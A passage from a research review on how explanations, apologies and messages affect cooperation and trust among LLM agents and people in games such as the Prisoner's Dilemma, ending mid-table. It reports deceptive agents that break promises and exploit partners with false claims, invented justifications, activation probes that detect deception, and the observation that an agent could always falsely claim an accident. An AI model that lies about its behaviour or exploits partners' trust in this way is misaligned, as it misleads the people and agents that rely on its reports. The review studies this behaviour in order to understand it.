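A model that chooses badly may have misjudged its partner, or it may have judged its partner correctly and then drawn the wrong conclusion about what to do. To separate these, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and told the model the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, given everything it had seen so far. They then compared the model's decisions with and without this help wherever the preceding events were the same and both answers were valid:

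| Model | Decisions compared | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 59 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39 | 2 | 0 |

With the probabilities, the seven models corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones in 396 decisions. Most of the decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement. The apparent exception, Qwen, may have improved its formatting as much as its judgement. It got all three decisions right in 20 of the 24 scenarios with the probabilities and in only 12 without them, but in six of its eight improved decisions, a valid answer replaced one that Chu and Huang could not use. Each model also went through each scenario only once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions could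 be chance.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a clearer view of a partner leads to better decisions, and the benefit was small. It doesn't quite settle whether explanations help, because the model could in principle have worked out these probabilities itself, while a true explanation can contain new facts.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose which of two peers should answer an arithmetic question, 50 times in a row, and showed them how often each peer had been right so far. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B often settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the less accurate one. An agent that drops a partner this way stops collecting evidence about it, so a partner that has a little bad luck early on can lose all its future work.

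A standard remedy is to score each peer by

score = success rate + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the agent has asked that peer, and to choose the higher score. The second term favours a peer that the agent has seldom tried. Suppose that by round ten one peer has answered five of eight questions correctly and the other one of two. Their scores are 1.16 and 1.57, so the agent should go back to the second peer, despite its lower success rate.

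Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. With only the record, the model was mostly choosing the worse peer by the end of half of the runs. That fell to 23% of runs when they gave it the formula to work out for itself, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores. This experiment used only one small model and a much simpler task than Chu and Huang's, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that an explanation may help more if it also spells out what the listener should do differently, as in "check my frozen shipments and leave the rest". However, this advice would come from an agent with an interest in the decision.

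### Knowing who the saboteur is

A group can have the same difficulty using what its members know. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over 20 projects in turn, each with five issues to settle. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but a deal needed only four of the five votes, and each project had at least one deal that was good enough for the other four. After each negotiation, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and could carry only those scores into the next one.

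The agents soon worked out whom to distrust. In the main group, by the fifth game, between 82.5% and 100% of their assessments gave the saboteur the lowest score. This alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Agreements became more common only when Sarker and colleagues also gave the agents guidance on how to use the scores in proposals and votes. These are the results for Grok-4.1-Fast, in a group with one hard bargainer, when the agents chose their own criteria for trust:

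| What the agents had | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Their own scores | 45.0% |
| Guidance, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Guidance, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Guidance, with the scores that agents had formed without it | 61.5% |
| Guidance, with their own scores | 68.5% |

The scores are the same in the second and fifth rows, so the 16.5-point difference between them comes entirely from how the agents used the scores. The rows with fixed and random scores show that guidance did not work as well without accurate scores. In the last row, the honest agents also gained 45% more value than they did without scores. Guidance made no significant difference for Gemini-2.5-Flash, although Gemini was better than Grok at identifying the saboteur with this method.

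Many negotiations failed when an honest agent held out for better terms and joined the saboteur in voting against an acceptable deal. The honest agent usually knew who the saboteur was. The saboteur was certain to refuse, so the honest agent's vote would decide the outcome, but the agent recognised this in its private reasoning in only 0.8% of cases.

The agents gave public reasons for every proposal and vote, so the experiment also provides some evidence of how an agent's record affects the way others receive its reasons. Without scores, agents privately discussed the proposer's credibility in about 2% of votes. With scores, Grok did so in over 90%. Agents gave less weight to the reasons of proposers they distrusted, and one wrote that it would put "very little weight on their claims". This was usually justified, because most of the distrusted proposals came from the saboteur. The exception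 was Gemini when it scored the others on a fixed list of measures. Most of the distrusted proposals it voted on then came from honest hard bargainers, who had a truthful reason for their past refusals but were less likely to have it considered.

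## Language-model agents that explain or apologise

The unreliable teammate in Chen's game could not tell the others why its answers had been wrong. In two studies from November 2026, a language-model agent that has just defected can say something about it before its partner moves again. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) let agents message each other throughout a long game. Ufeoshi and colleagues gave agents one chance to apologise, and in some trials let them add a payment.

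### Messages in a noisy game

Tirapongprasert and colleagues had pairs of agents play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game flipped each intended move 10% of the time, so two players who always meant to cooperate would still see an accidental defection in about one round in five. In half of the games, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and its partner read the sentence before the next round, so an agent that had just defected could say why.

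Every agent ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, and had one of three characters that the other player could not see. Neutral agents had no special instructions. Benevolent agents were told to care about the other player's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive it, although they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and could mislead the other player if that helped. Each pairing of characters played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

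After both players had defected, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If those chances stayed constant, the agent would take about 11 rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages and between four and five with them, which is a big difference in a 30-round game. The difference was in what agents did, not just in what they believed. Benevolent agents changed less. They meant to cooperate in 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them.

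Two games between neutral agents show how this could happen. In the silent game, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. Each agent then responded to the other's last move, and one would return to cooperating just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had given up on cooperating, and they defected until the end. In the other game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote, "I'm playing Defect this round, but I hope we can both cooperate moving forward." Both cooperated in round 18 and in most rounds after that.

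Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret that message as treating the recent defections as noise. But it doesn't mention an accident or any other reason for defecting. It admits the defection and expresses a hope about the future, which is closer to a promise than an explanation. The 0.22 figure has the same problem. If both players mean to cooperate, noise makes both defect in only 1% of rounds, so most mutual defections probably included at least one deliberate defection, for which "it was an accident" would have been a false excuse. The agents may have needed a way to agree on when to stop retaliating, and a message saying "let's both cooperate next round" provides that without explaining the defections.

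The experiment can't settle this, because it compares agents that can talk with agents that can't. Those that could talk were able to explain their past behaviour, make promises, or simply be friendly, and any of these might have made their partners more forgiving. To isolate the effect of explanations, an experimenter would have to let agents talk in both conditions and control whether they explained their behaviour.

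### How much a message revealed

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured how far an agent's message helped to predict its next move. They used mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent cooperates with probability p, the uncertainty about its move, in bits, is

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This uncertainty is 1 bit if the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and 0 if its move is certain. Given the moves already visible, messages from benevolent agents removed 0.50 bits on average and messages from neutral agents removed 0.49. For a partner that started with no idea what the agent would do, removing 0.50 bits would be like going from 50% to 89% sure of its move. Messages from deceptive agents removed 0.02 bits, which would be like going from 50% to 58%.

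A low figure does not prove that an agent lies. An agent that nearly always defects will score low even if it is honest, because its partner can already predict most of its actions without hearing what it says. The deceptive agents did defect most of the time, so their 0.02 bits partly reflect how predictable they were. A high figure does not prove honesty either, because an agent that always did the opposite of what it said would score as highly as an honest one. A partner that had noticed the pattern could predict its actions perfectly.

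Counting broken promises gives clearer evidence of lying. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. Deceptive agents promised to cooperate in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated. By Bayes' rule, a partner that knew it was facing a deceptive agent should have treated a promise to cooperate as weak evidence that the agent would defect.

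Tirapongprasert and colleagues count an agent as lying if it promises to cooperate and then defects, or if it claims that a deliberate defection was an accident. Only the second kind of lie is an explanation of past behaviour. They don't count it separately, so the results do not show how often agents used this excuse or how often it worked.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, deceivers gained little because their partners stopped cooperating and both players scored poorly. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average scores to model a large population in which the more successful characters spread, and recalculated it 2,000 times to allow for chance. A population of deceivers could persist in 26% of these calculations without messages, but deceivers died out when messages were included.

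### A deceiver that nobody could shut out

The same kind of message had the opposite effect in a public goods game for four agents. The agents share an orchard instead of paying into a pot. In each round, an agent either harvests a share of the apples or cleans up waste, which earns it nothing. Eight units of waste build up every round and each cleaner removes four, so it takes two cleaners to keep up. If too much waste accumulates, the harvest shrinks and eventually fails for everyone.

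Tirapongprasert and colleagues put one deceptive agent into a group with three others of the same character, and recorded average payoffs per round:

| The other three agents | Deceiver, no messages | Deceiver, with messages | Each other agent, no messages | Each other agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

Among benevolent agents, the deceiver's share of the group's total earnings rose from 37% to 63%. The deceiver said that it was cleaning, or would clean, in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other three agents cleaned more. Without messages, each cleaned about 62% of the time, and together they removed roughly 7.5 units of waste per round, slightly less than the orchard produced. With messages, each cleaned between 71% and 78% of the time, and together they removed between 8.5 and 9.4 units,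 enough to keep the orchard going without the deceiver's help.

The games differ in how precisely a victim can punish a liar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that stops cooperating punishes only its partner. An agent that stops cleaning the orchard harms the deceiver, but also itself and the two agents that have done their share. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also point to "the anonymity of blame" in a group, where no single agent has a strong reason to challenge a liar. But the prompt listed by name what each agent had done in recent rounds, so any agent could have compared the deceiver's words with its record.

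An agent that hears a doubtful explanation therefore needs some way to act on its doubts. A client choosing among delivery agents can do so by switching to another, but a member of a fixed team that shares its results may be unable to.

Messages did not always help honest groups either. When three neutral agents shared the orchard with a benevolent one, the group's total payoff fell from 9.38 to 8.38 once the agents could send messages. They cleaned too much and left apples on the trees.

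### Signs of deception inside the model

Before each move, the agents reasoned in text that their opponents never saw. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether that text would have revealed a deceiver. They took rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a deceptive agent promised to cooperate but defected, and trained a program to distinguish deliberate defections from those in which the agent had meant to cooperate but noise had flipped its move. They scored the program by how often it would rate a random deliberate defection as more likely to be deliberate than a random accidental one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.

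A program that counted words and word pairs in the private reasoning scored 0.50, no better than guessing. A program that used the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes its answer, scored 1.00. The score from the messages was 0.65.

The contrast is striking, but it rests on only 25 accidents in 1,261 rounds. Counting words is also crude, and a person or a capable language model might have found signs that it missed. The program that succeeded read the activations at the moment the agent stated its move. A model about to write "Defect" must represent that word somehow, so the program may have detected the choice of move rather than a plan to deceive. Another company's agent would not normally have access to the activations or the private reasoning, so it would have to rely on the message and the record.

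### Apologies between copies of the same model

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested a much shorter exchange. They told two copies of the same model that the pair had just played a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and what each had chosen. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust, future benefit and politeness. Each saw the other's message and reason before choosing its next move, which ended the trial. Some agents also received an invented account of the round before. The experiment covered four models and three sets of payoffs, and produced 8,640 records, including those from trials that allowed payments.

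GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. When only one agent had defected and it apologised, the two agents then cooperated at quite different rates:

| Model | Apologising agent cooperated | Its partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

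Apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were thus good predictors of what the apologising agent would do, yet many of their partners defected. Those partners may have believed the apologies and taken advantage of them. In one set of payoffs, players received 2 penalty points each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got none and the other got 10. A partner that expected a 96% chance of cooperation would get 2.32 penalty points on average by cooperating and 0.24 by defecting. The prompt described the game as repeated, which gave the partner some reason to cooperate, but we can't tell from a defection alone whether the partner acted out of distrust, greed or revenge.

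When both agents had defected, both copies of GPT-5.5 always cooperated after an apology, and both copies of Gemini almost always did. Neither agent had exploited the other in those cases, so neither had a reason to retaliate.

Mistral often apologised and then defected. In trials without an earlier history, it apologised every time its partner had exploited it, although it had done nothing wrong. Both copies apologised and then defected in all 30 of these trials. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (49% of the time) than if it had not (94%).

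Claude showed the opposite pattern. After defecting alone, it cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't, and its partner cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one. These figures don't establish that apologising helps, because Claude chose when to apologise. It did so about 70% of the time when told that both agents had apologised in the previous round, and 23% when told that only it had. Earlier apologies from both sides might themselves encourage cooperation, whatever Claude said next. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting alone, so we don't know how often their partners would have cooperated without an apology. Ufeoshi and colleagues say that their results describe associations, not effects.

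The experiment is also not a close test of explaining past behaviour, because the reasons on the list are for apologising, not for defecting. These reasons also predicted later behaviour poorly. When Claude had defected alone and chose "repair trust", both agents cooperated in about 74% of trials, compared with about 23% for Mistral. A few messages did explain the defection. One copy of Mistral wrote, "I chose OptionA to reduce penalties, but I regret the imbalance." But Ufeoshi and colleagues had invented the defection, so the model had never made the choice it was explaining. An experiment on whether true explanations help would need agents to explain decisions they had actually made.

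Some exchanges failed because the agents misunderstood the game. Option A meant defecting, but in one trial Claude explained that it had played A "to balance things out" and proposed that both agents "cooperate with OptionA going forward". Its partner agreed, and both defected. Anyone who read only the messages would have counted this as a successful repair.

### Apologies with a payment

In 480 of the trials, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points from the round before. These are the results when one agent had defected alone, from 30 trials per model:

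| Model | Apologies with a payment | Average payment | Apologising agent then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

In the 22 trials where Gemini apologised without paying, it still cooperated every time, but its partner cooperated in only 4. In the 8 trials where Gemini paid, its partner always cooperated. If payment and cooperation were unrelated, a difference that extreme would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Gemini's usual payment of 5 points also divided the old 10-point penalty equally, which may have settled the partner's grievance without changing its expectations.

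But Gemini decided when to pay, and it wrote different messages when it did. With one payment, it wrote that it was sharing the penalty equally to prove that it wanted to cooperate. In a trial without a payment, it wrote that it could not take on extra points but was "fully committed" to cooperating. Its partner might have been reacting to that excuse. Gemini's partner cooperated in 12 of the 30 trials (40%), no better than the 46% when payments were impossible. Perhaps payments helped, but apologies without one looked worse once the partner knew that Gemini could have paid. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because most of the trials behind the 46% included an earlier history.

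Payment did not reliably indicate cooperation for Claude or Mistral. Both copies of Claude cooperated in 3 of the 14 trials in which the apologising copy paid, and in 9 of the 16 in which it didn't. Mistral paid in all 30 trials and then defected in 12. A costly apology is informative only if agents that plan to defect won't pay for it, and Mistral paid whatever it planned to do. It is also doubtful that the payment was a real sacrifice, because the points came from a finished round and afterwards affected only the numbers in the next prompt.

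### Partners that take words differently

Ufeoshi and colleagues' agents all faced copies of themselves, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues' agents all ran on Gemma. A company's agent will often deal with agents built on other models, which may interpret the same words differently. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of five agents running on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. In each of ten rounds, every agent privately planned its move, publicly announced a move, and then chose what to do. The announcements concern future moves, but the results show how far agents running on one model will act on what agents running on another say.

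No model was consistently honest. Llama broke 10% of its announcements in a fishing game and 99% in a game about going to a crowded bar. Claude broke none in a game that rewarded matching the least effort in the group, and 62% in one where somebody had to volunteer to give up part of their payoff. Where agents broke the most announcements, they had usually written the lie into their private plans. The deceptive Gemma agents' private reasoning, by contrast, seemed to reveal nothing. This may be because Shi and colleagues asked their agents directly what they intended to do and what they would say.

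A record of honesty in one kind of task may therefore be weak evidence of honesty in another. An agent that explained itself truthfully when it had nothing to gain from lying could still lie about a failure that might lose it a contract.

In one game, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal. When different models played together, some earned far less than others. A single Llama agent earned 0.02 points per round among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each, and 0.82 among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though after every round each agent saw who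 had broken its word and gave the others trust scores from 1 to 5, which it saw again in the next round.

Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others. Its average payoff among the Claude agents fell to −0.10. Hearing more from other agents does not protect a model that gives their words too much weight. If such a model also accepted excuses at face value, a partner could exploit it repeatedly by apologising each time.

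When Claude and GPT agents dined together, they all ordered the expensive meal in every round. At first they announced cheap meals, but by the fourth round they announced their real choices. As they learned that their partners were honest, their trust scores for each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but their choices and payoffs stayed the same.

### Invented reasons

Language models can also produce a reason for something they never decided to do. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) deliberately had models do this in a game called the Stag Hunt. Each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is always worth 2 points. A stag is worth 4 points to each player that hunts it if enough players do, and nothing otherwise. The agents took turns, and each publicly reported its choice with a one-sentence justification.

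For some agents, the simulator secretly reversed the choice and had the same model write a new justification to fit. If an agent chose the stag, the others were shown a choice of hare and a plausible reason for it. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time when one agent's choices were reversed and 12% of the time when four agents' choices were.

Most of that collapse occurred because the simulator changed the agents' moves as well as their reports, not because agents were misled. If all five agents chose the stag and the simulator reversed four of those choices, only one agent was left hunting it. Judged by the agents' original choices, 78% of the hunts would still have succeeded. The honest agents chose the stag less often as the number of reversals increased, and they were more likely to choose it if more of the others had reported doing so. But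 they were responding to the reported moves as well as the justifications, and the study does not separate the two effects. To measure the harm done by false reasons, an experimenter would have to change what agents say without changing their moves.

The study shows that one extra request to the model is enough to make a false account match a record. A client that only checks an explanation against the visible facts would not catch this, because the simulator had altered both the explanation and the facts. The client would need evidence that the speaker could not rewrite, such as a log kept by somebody else.

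### No random assignment so far

Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned an explanation of one agent's past behaviour and measured what another agent then did. The searches were not exhaustive, so such an experiment may exist. In the nearest experiments, Buyl and colleagues instead gave models scripted friendly conversations, and Chu and Huang gave them exact probabilities about a partner without any reasons.

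Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) have the closest design, in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They replayed recorded games up to a decision, then independently varied whether the partner's last move had been cooperative and whether its new message stressed mutual benefit or its own interests. The messages were about what the partner valued and intended to do next. Had they explained its last move, this would have been almost the right experiment. The study also measured how likely the listener was to switch moves between rounds, which doesn't measure trust because a player can switch to defection as easily as to cooperation.

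In Gemma 2 9B, a selfish message raised expected switching by 12 percentage points compared with a cooperative message when the partner had just cooperated, but lowered it by 24 points when the partner had just defected. The other three models, all similarly small, also responded differently to the same words depending on the partner's last move. An explanation could likewise work for an agent with one kind of record and fail for an agent with another, so an experiment that used only one record might give a misleading answer.

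Lorè and colleagues also found that some of the effect of a message had little to do with its meaning. In their main experiment, pairs of agents played four games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages cut the average rate at which agents switched moves from 64% to 19%. But without messages, two of the models switched in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one move was always better. The messages may mainly have broken a habit of switching that stronger models might not have.

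Lorè and colleagues replayed games with the partner's real message, with irrelevant text in its place, and with no message. Compared with no message, irrelevant text reduced Falcon 3 7B's expected switching by 4.8 points, about as much as the real message did (4.4 points). For Qwen 2.5 7B, irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4 points and the real message by 12.9. If an experiment compared an explanation only with no message, some of the apparent benefit could come simply from giving the model more text.

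## Experiments with people

Psychologists and economists have studied how people respond to excuses, apologies and explanations for much longer than anyone has studied language models. Some of their experiments randomly assigned people to hear a reason for a partner's behaviour, which no experiment with language-model agents seems to have done. Most of these experiments measured trust by asking people about it and gave them no decision with anything at stake, though the economists' games are the main exception.

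### A one-line excuse

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) limited the excuse to a single line. In the experiment, 312 people at the University of Nottingham played a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 4 in the high-return version or 3 in the low-return version. The game changed one intended move in eight to its opposite. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. Everyone changed partners when a game ended.

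In half of the sessions, players had to send a message with each move, either "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect). The partner then saw the message next to the move that the game had carried out. A defection labelled "I chose A" was therefore an excuse, meaning that the player had tried to cooperate and the game had flipped the move. The excuse was cheap talk about past behaviour. The table shows how often players meant to cooperate:

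| Version | Messages | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High return | no | 47% | 33% |
| High return | yes | 60% | 44% |
| Low return | no | 39% | 25% |
| Low return | yes | 28% | 21% |

Messages clearly helped in the high-return version. Given the payoffs, the increase in cooperation raised average earnings from about 0.75 to 0.91 points a round. The evidence that messages did harm in the low-return version is weaker. The drop in cooperation was only marginally significant in first rounds (p = 0.06) and could easily be chance over all rounds (p = 0.31).

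The returns determine whether cooperation is in a player's own interest. In the high-return version, two players can both plan to cooperate until they see a defection and then defect for good, and neither gains by abandoning the plan. In the low-return version, this plan fails because future cooperation is worth too little to outweigh the gain from defecting now. Arechar and colleagues suggest that "I meant to cooperate" isn't credible in the low-return version, and that hearing it may make players more suspicious.

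The excuse was usually a lie. Only 24% of the defections labelled "I chose A" were accidents in the high-return version, and 8% in the low-return version. The excuse was still somewhat informative, because nearly everyone who meant to cooperate said so, while about 40% of those who meant to defect also claimed to have chosen A. By Bayes' rule, the message multiplied the odds that a defection was an accident by about 2.5, which raised the chance of an accident from roughly 10% to 24% in the high-return version and from roughly 4% to 8% in the low-return version. The excuse was equally informative in both versions, but fewer people meant to cooperate in the low-return one.

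Players treated the excuse as worth something. These are the rates at which they cooperated after a partner's defection, depending on what the partner had said and done:

| Partner's last two rounds | High return | Low return |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected and said "I chose A" | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and said "I chose B" | 29% | 14% |
| Defected twice and said "I chose A" both times | 16% | 7% |

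The fall after a second excuse makes sense, because a player who always means to cooperate will have accidents in both of two given rounds only one time in 64.

This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because people made a decision with money at stake after receiving an explanation of past behaviour. But the players chose their own messages, and the alternative to the excuse was a confession. A partner who reads "I chose B" learns that the defection was almost certainly deliberate, so part of the gap between 52% and 29% may come from the harm done by confessing. Arechar and colleagues left out the option of silence to keep the players' strategies simple enough to analyse.

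*Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the high-return version of the game, players who said they had focused mainly on messages earned 0.97 points a round, compared with 0.88 for those who said they had focused mainly on moves. The first group also cooperated more, so the extra points may not have come from reading the messages.

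How far these results apply to software depends on the speakers as much as the listeners. Players admitted about 60% of their deliberate defections, although lying carried no penalty and most of them lied at least once. If all defectors had claimed an accident, listeners could have learned nothing from the excuse. A company can build an agent that always claims an accident, and a client that had learned how far to believe excuses by dealing with people would believe this agent too readily.

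### Free conversation

In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) had 458 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which one move in ten came out wrong and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Some pairs could not communicate. The others could write whatever they liked to each other, either for two minutes before the first round only, or for two minutes before the first round and 40 seconds before each later one.

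Dvorak and Fehrler also varied what players could see. Under perfect monitoring, each player learned what the partner had chosen. Under public monitoring, both saw how both moves came out, but not what the partner had intended. Under private monitoring, each saw only how the partner's move came out, so a player whose cooperative move came out as a defection would not know there was anything to explain unless the partner complained.

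This design helps to set an upper bound on the effect of explanations. In the opening chat, the two players have no shared past, so they can make plans and promises but have no behaviour to explain. Under public monitoring, the opening chat raised cooperation by 39 percentage points, and the later chats added another 17. Explanations can account for at most those 17 points, which also include the effects of renewed promises, apologies and reports of what each player had seen.

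The later chats were most useful for keeping cooperation going. With only an opening chat, cooperation fell over 11 rounds by 31 percentage points under public monitoring and by 35 under private monitoring. With a chat before every round, it fell by 8 points under public monitoring and by less than 1 under private monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, where nobody could mistake an accident for a betrayal, cooperation fell by only 10 points with just an opening chat.

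In the last three games, people also forgave more when they could keep talking:

| Behaviour | Monitoring | No chat | Opening chat | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates again after an apparent defection by the partner | public | 43% | 68% | 79% |
| | private | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| Returns to cooperation after defecting and seeing a defection | public | 8% | 14% | 34% |
| | private | 4% | 7% | 37% |

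The last two rows resemble the noisy game that language models played. In both cases, players may simply have needed a way to agree on when to start again.

According to Dvorak and Fehrler, players used the chats mainly to coordinate and to share information, and under private monitoring many truthfully told their partners what they had seen. A message such as "Your move came out as a defection" reports what happened, and the partner may need that report before explaining the move. To separate the effects of reporting and explaining, an experimenter could let some pairs discuss only what had happened and let others also discuss why.

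Free chat raised cooperation far more than the fixed messages used by Arechar and colleagues. They had expected their messages to have a smaller effect because they were impersonal. They mention an earlier public goods experiment in which chat rooms worked almost as well as meeting face to face, while sending numbers by computer had no effect. Much of the benefit of talking may therefore come from things other than stating the cause of one's behaviour. Artificial agents can also use chat to make plans and compare observations, if they understand each other's messages and gain from cooperating.

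### Apologising or denying

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports two experiments on how people accused of letting somebody down can repair trust. Admitting the failure and expressing regret worked better than denying it when the accusation concerned competence, but denial worked better when the accusation concerned integrity.

Kim and colleagues explain this by how people read single acts. When people judge skill, they give successes more weight than failures, because a skilled person can have a bad day but an unskilled one cannot easily perform brilliantly. One home run is therefore enough for them to see somebody as a home run hitter. When they judge honesty, they give dishonest acts more weight than honest ones, because a dishonest person often behaves well but people assume that an honest one never steals. They would therefore see somebody who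 embezzled once as an embezzler.

A client can express the same idea in odds. Suppose it is 90% sure that an agent is good, or odds of 9 to 1. Competent agents miss a deadline 20% of the time and incompetent ones 60%, so one missed deadline cuts the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Honest agents falsify a delivery record 1% of the time and dishonest ones 30%, so one false record cuts the odds to 0.3 to 1, or 23%. Admitting the missed deadline does the agent fairly little harm, and regret may suggest that it will do better, but admitting the false record destroys most of the client's trust. If a denial leaves the client thinking that the accusation is only half likely to be true, its belief that the agent is good is about 57%, halfway between 23% and 90%.

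The advantage of denial gives guilty agents a reason to deny, so a response that repairs trust can also make it less calibrated. Kim and colleagues also found that this advantage depends on later evidence. Trust recovered better if the accused had apologised and later evidence showed guilt, or had denied the accusation and later evidence showed innocence. If a software agent's partners can query its provenance record, such evidence should appear quickly, so denial is a poor strategy for a guilty agent even when the failure concerns its integrity.

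The evidence on integrity is mixed. Kim and colleagues mention experiments in which people judged politicians more favourably if they denied misconduct, but also a study by Bottom and colleagues in which apologies restored cooperation better than denials after one player had taken advantage of another. Perhaps denials worked less well in the game because a player who has just lost points knows what happened, whereas someone reading about a politician cannot tell whether the accusation is true.

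Experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that apology damages trust more than denial does in some situations, as Fuoli notes in *denial outperforms apology*. Experts in crisis communication, by contrast, have generally considered apology best for a company's image. Kim and colleagues measured people's beliefs about a stranger and their stated willingness to rely on that stranger, so their results are better evidence about beliefs than about trust decisions.

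Neither response necessarily explains the failure, since an apology need not name a cause and a denial disputes what happened. The distinction between competence and integrity is still useful for explanations, because the cause often determines which kind of failure it was. For the same late parcel, a client will judge the delivery agent's equipment if the agent says "our refrigeration unit broke", but its honesty if the agent says "we gave your slot to a customer who paid more".

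A client program could use this distinction without human intuitions about character, but someone would have to supply the probabilities. The reputation formula earlier in this report counts a missed deadline and a false record as one failure each.

### Late rides and hotel reviews

Two studies have tracked what customers did in real markets. For *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had been late. They randomly varied whether a rider received an apology by email, what kind of apology it was, and whether a $5 coupon came with it.

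The most effective apology included a coupon, and apologies without one did little to bring riders back. Some were worse than sending nothing, especially repeated apologies and those that promised to do better. A promise raises expectations, so the next late car may do more damage.

This experiment is strong evidence about behaviour, because the researchers assigned the treatments at random and could observe later spending. It is weaker evidence about trust, because a coupon makes the next ride cheaper, so a rider can use it while still expecting the car to be late. The experiment varied apologies, promises and payments, so it didn't test whether riders would have responded to being told a specific and believable cause, such as a burst water main on the driver's route.

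The hotel study has the opposite difficulty, because hotels' replies to reviews can contain explanations but nobody assigned the replies at random. *Online Reputation Management* (Proserpio and Zervas, 2017) compared hotels' ratings on TripAdvisor, where many managers reply, with the same hotels' ratings on Expedia, where few do. After a hotel began to reply, its TripAdvisor ratings rose by 0.12 stars relative to Expedia, and it received 12% more reviews. A general improvement in the hotel should have raised its ratings on both sites.

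The increase may come mostly from a change in the reviews guests write, rather than from readers forgiving old failures. Proserpio and Zervas found that hotels that replied to reviews received fewer but longer negative ones, and they suggest that unhappy guests are less willing to leave a short, poorly supported complaint if they expect the manager to answer. In a market of software agents, a similar effect could mislead clients that rely on ratings, because an agent that discourages reviewers from reporting failures may get a higher score without providing better service.

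### A robot that refuses to help

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer game in which a person and a robot search a burning building together. They have to deal with some fires together. Halfway through, the player calls for help and the robot doesn't come. It tells half of the players only "I'm busy", and tells the others that it has to help someone out of the building first. In both versions the robot really is helping someone out, but the players can't see this. It becomes available again after 30 seconds.

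The 38 players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at several points:

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
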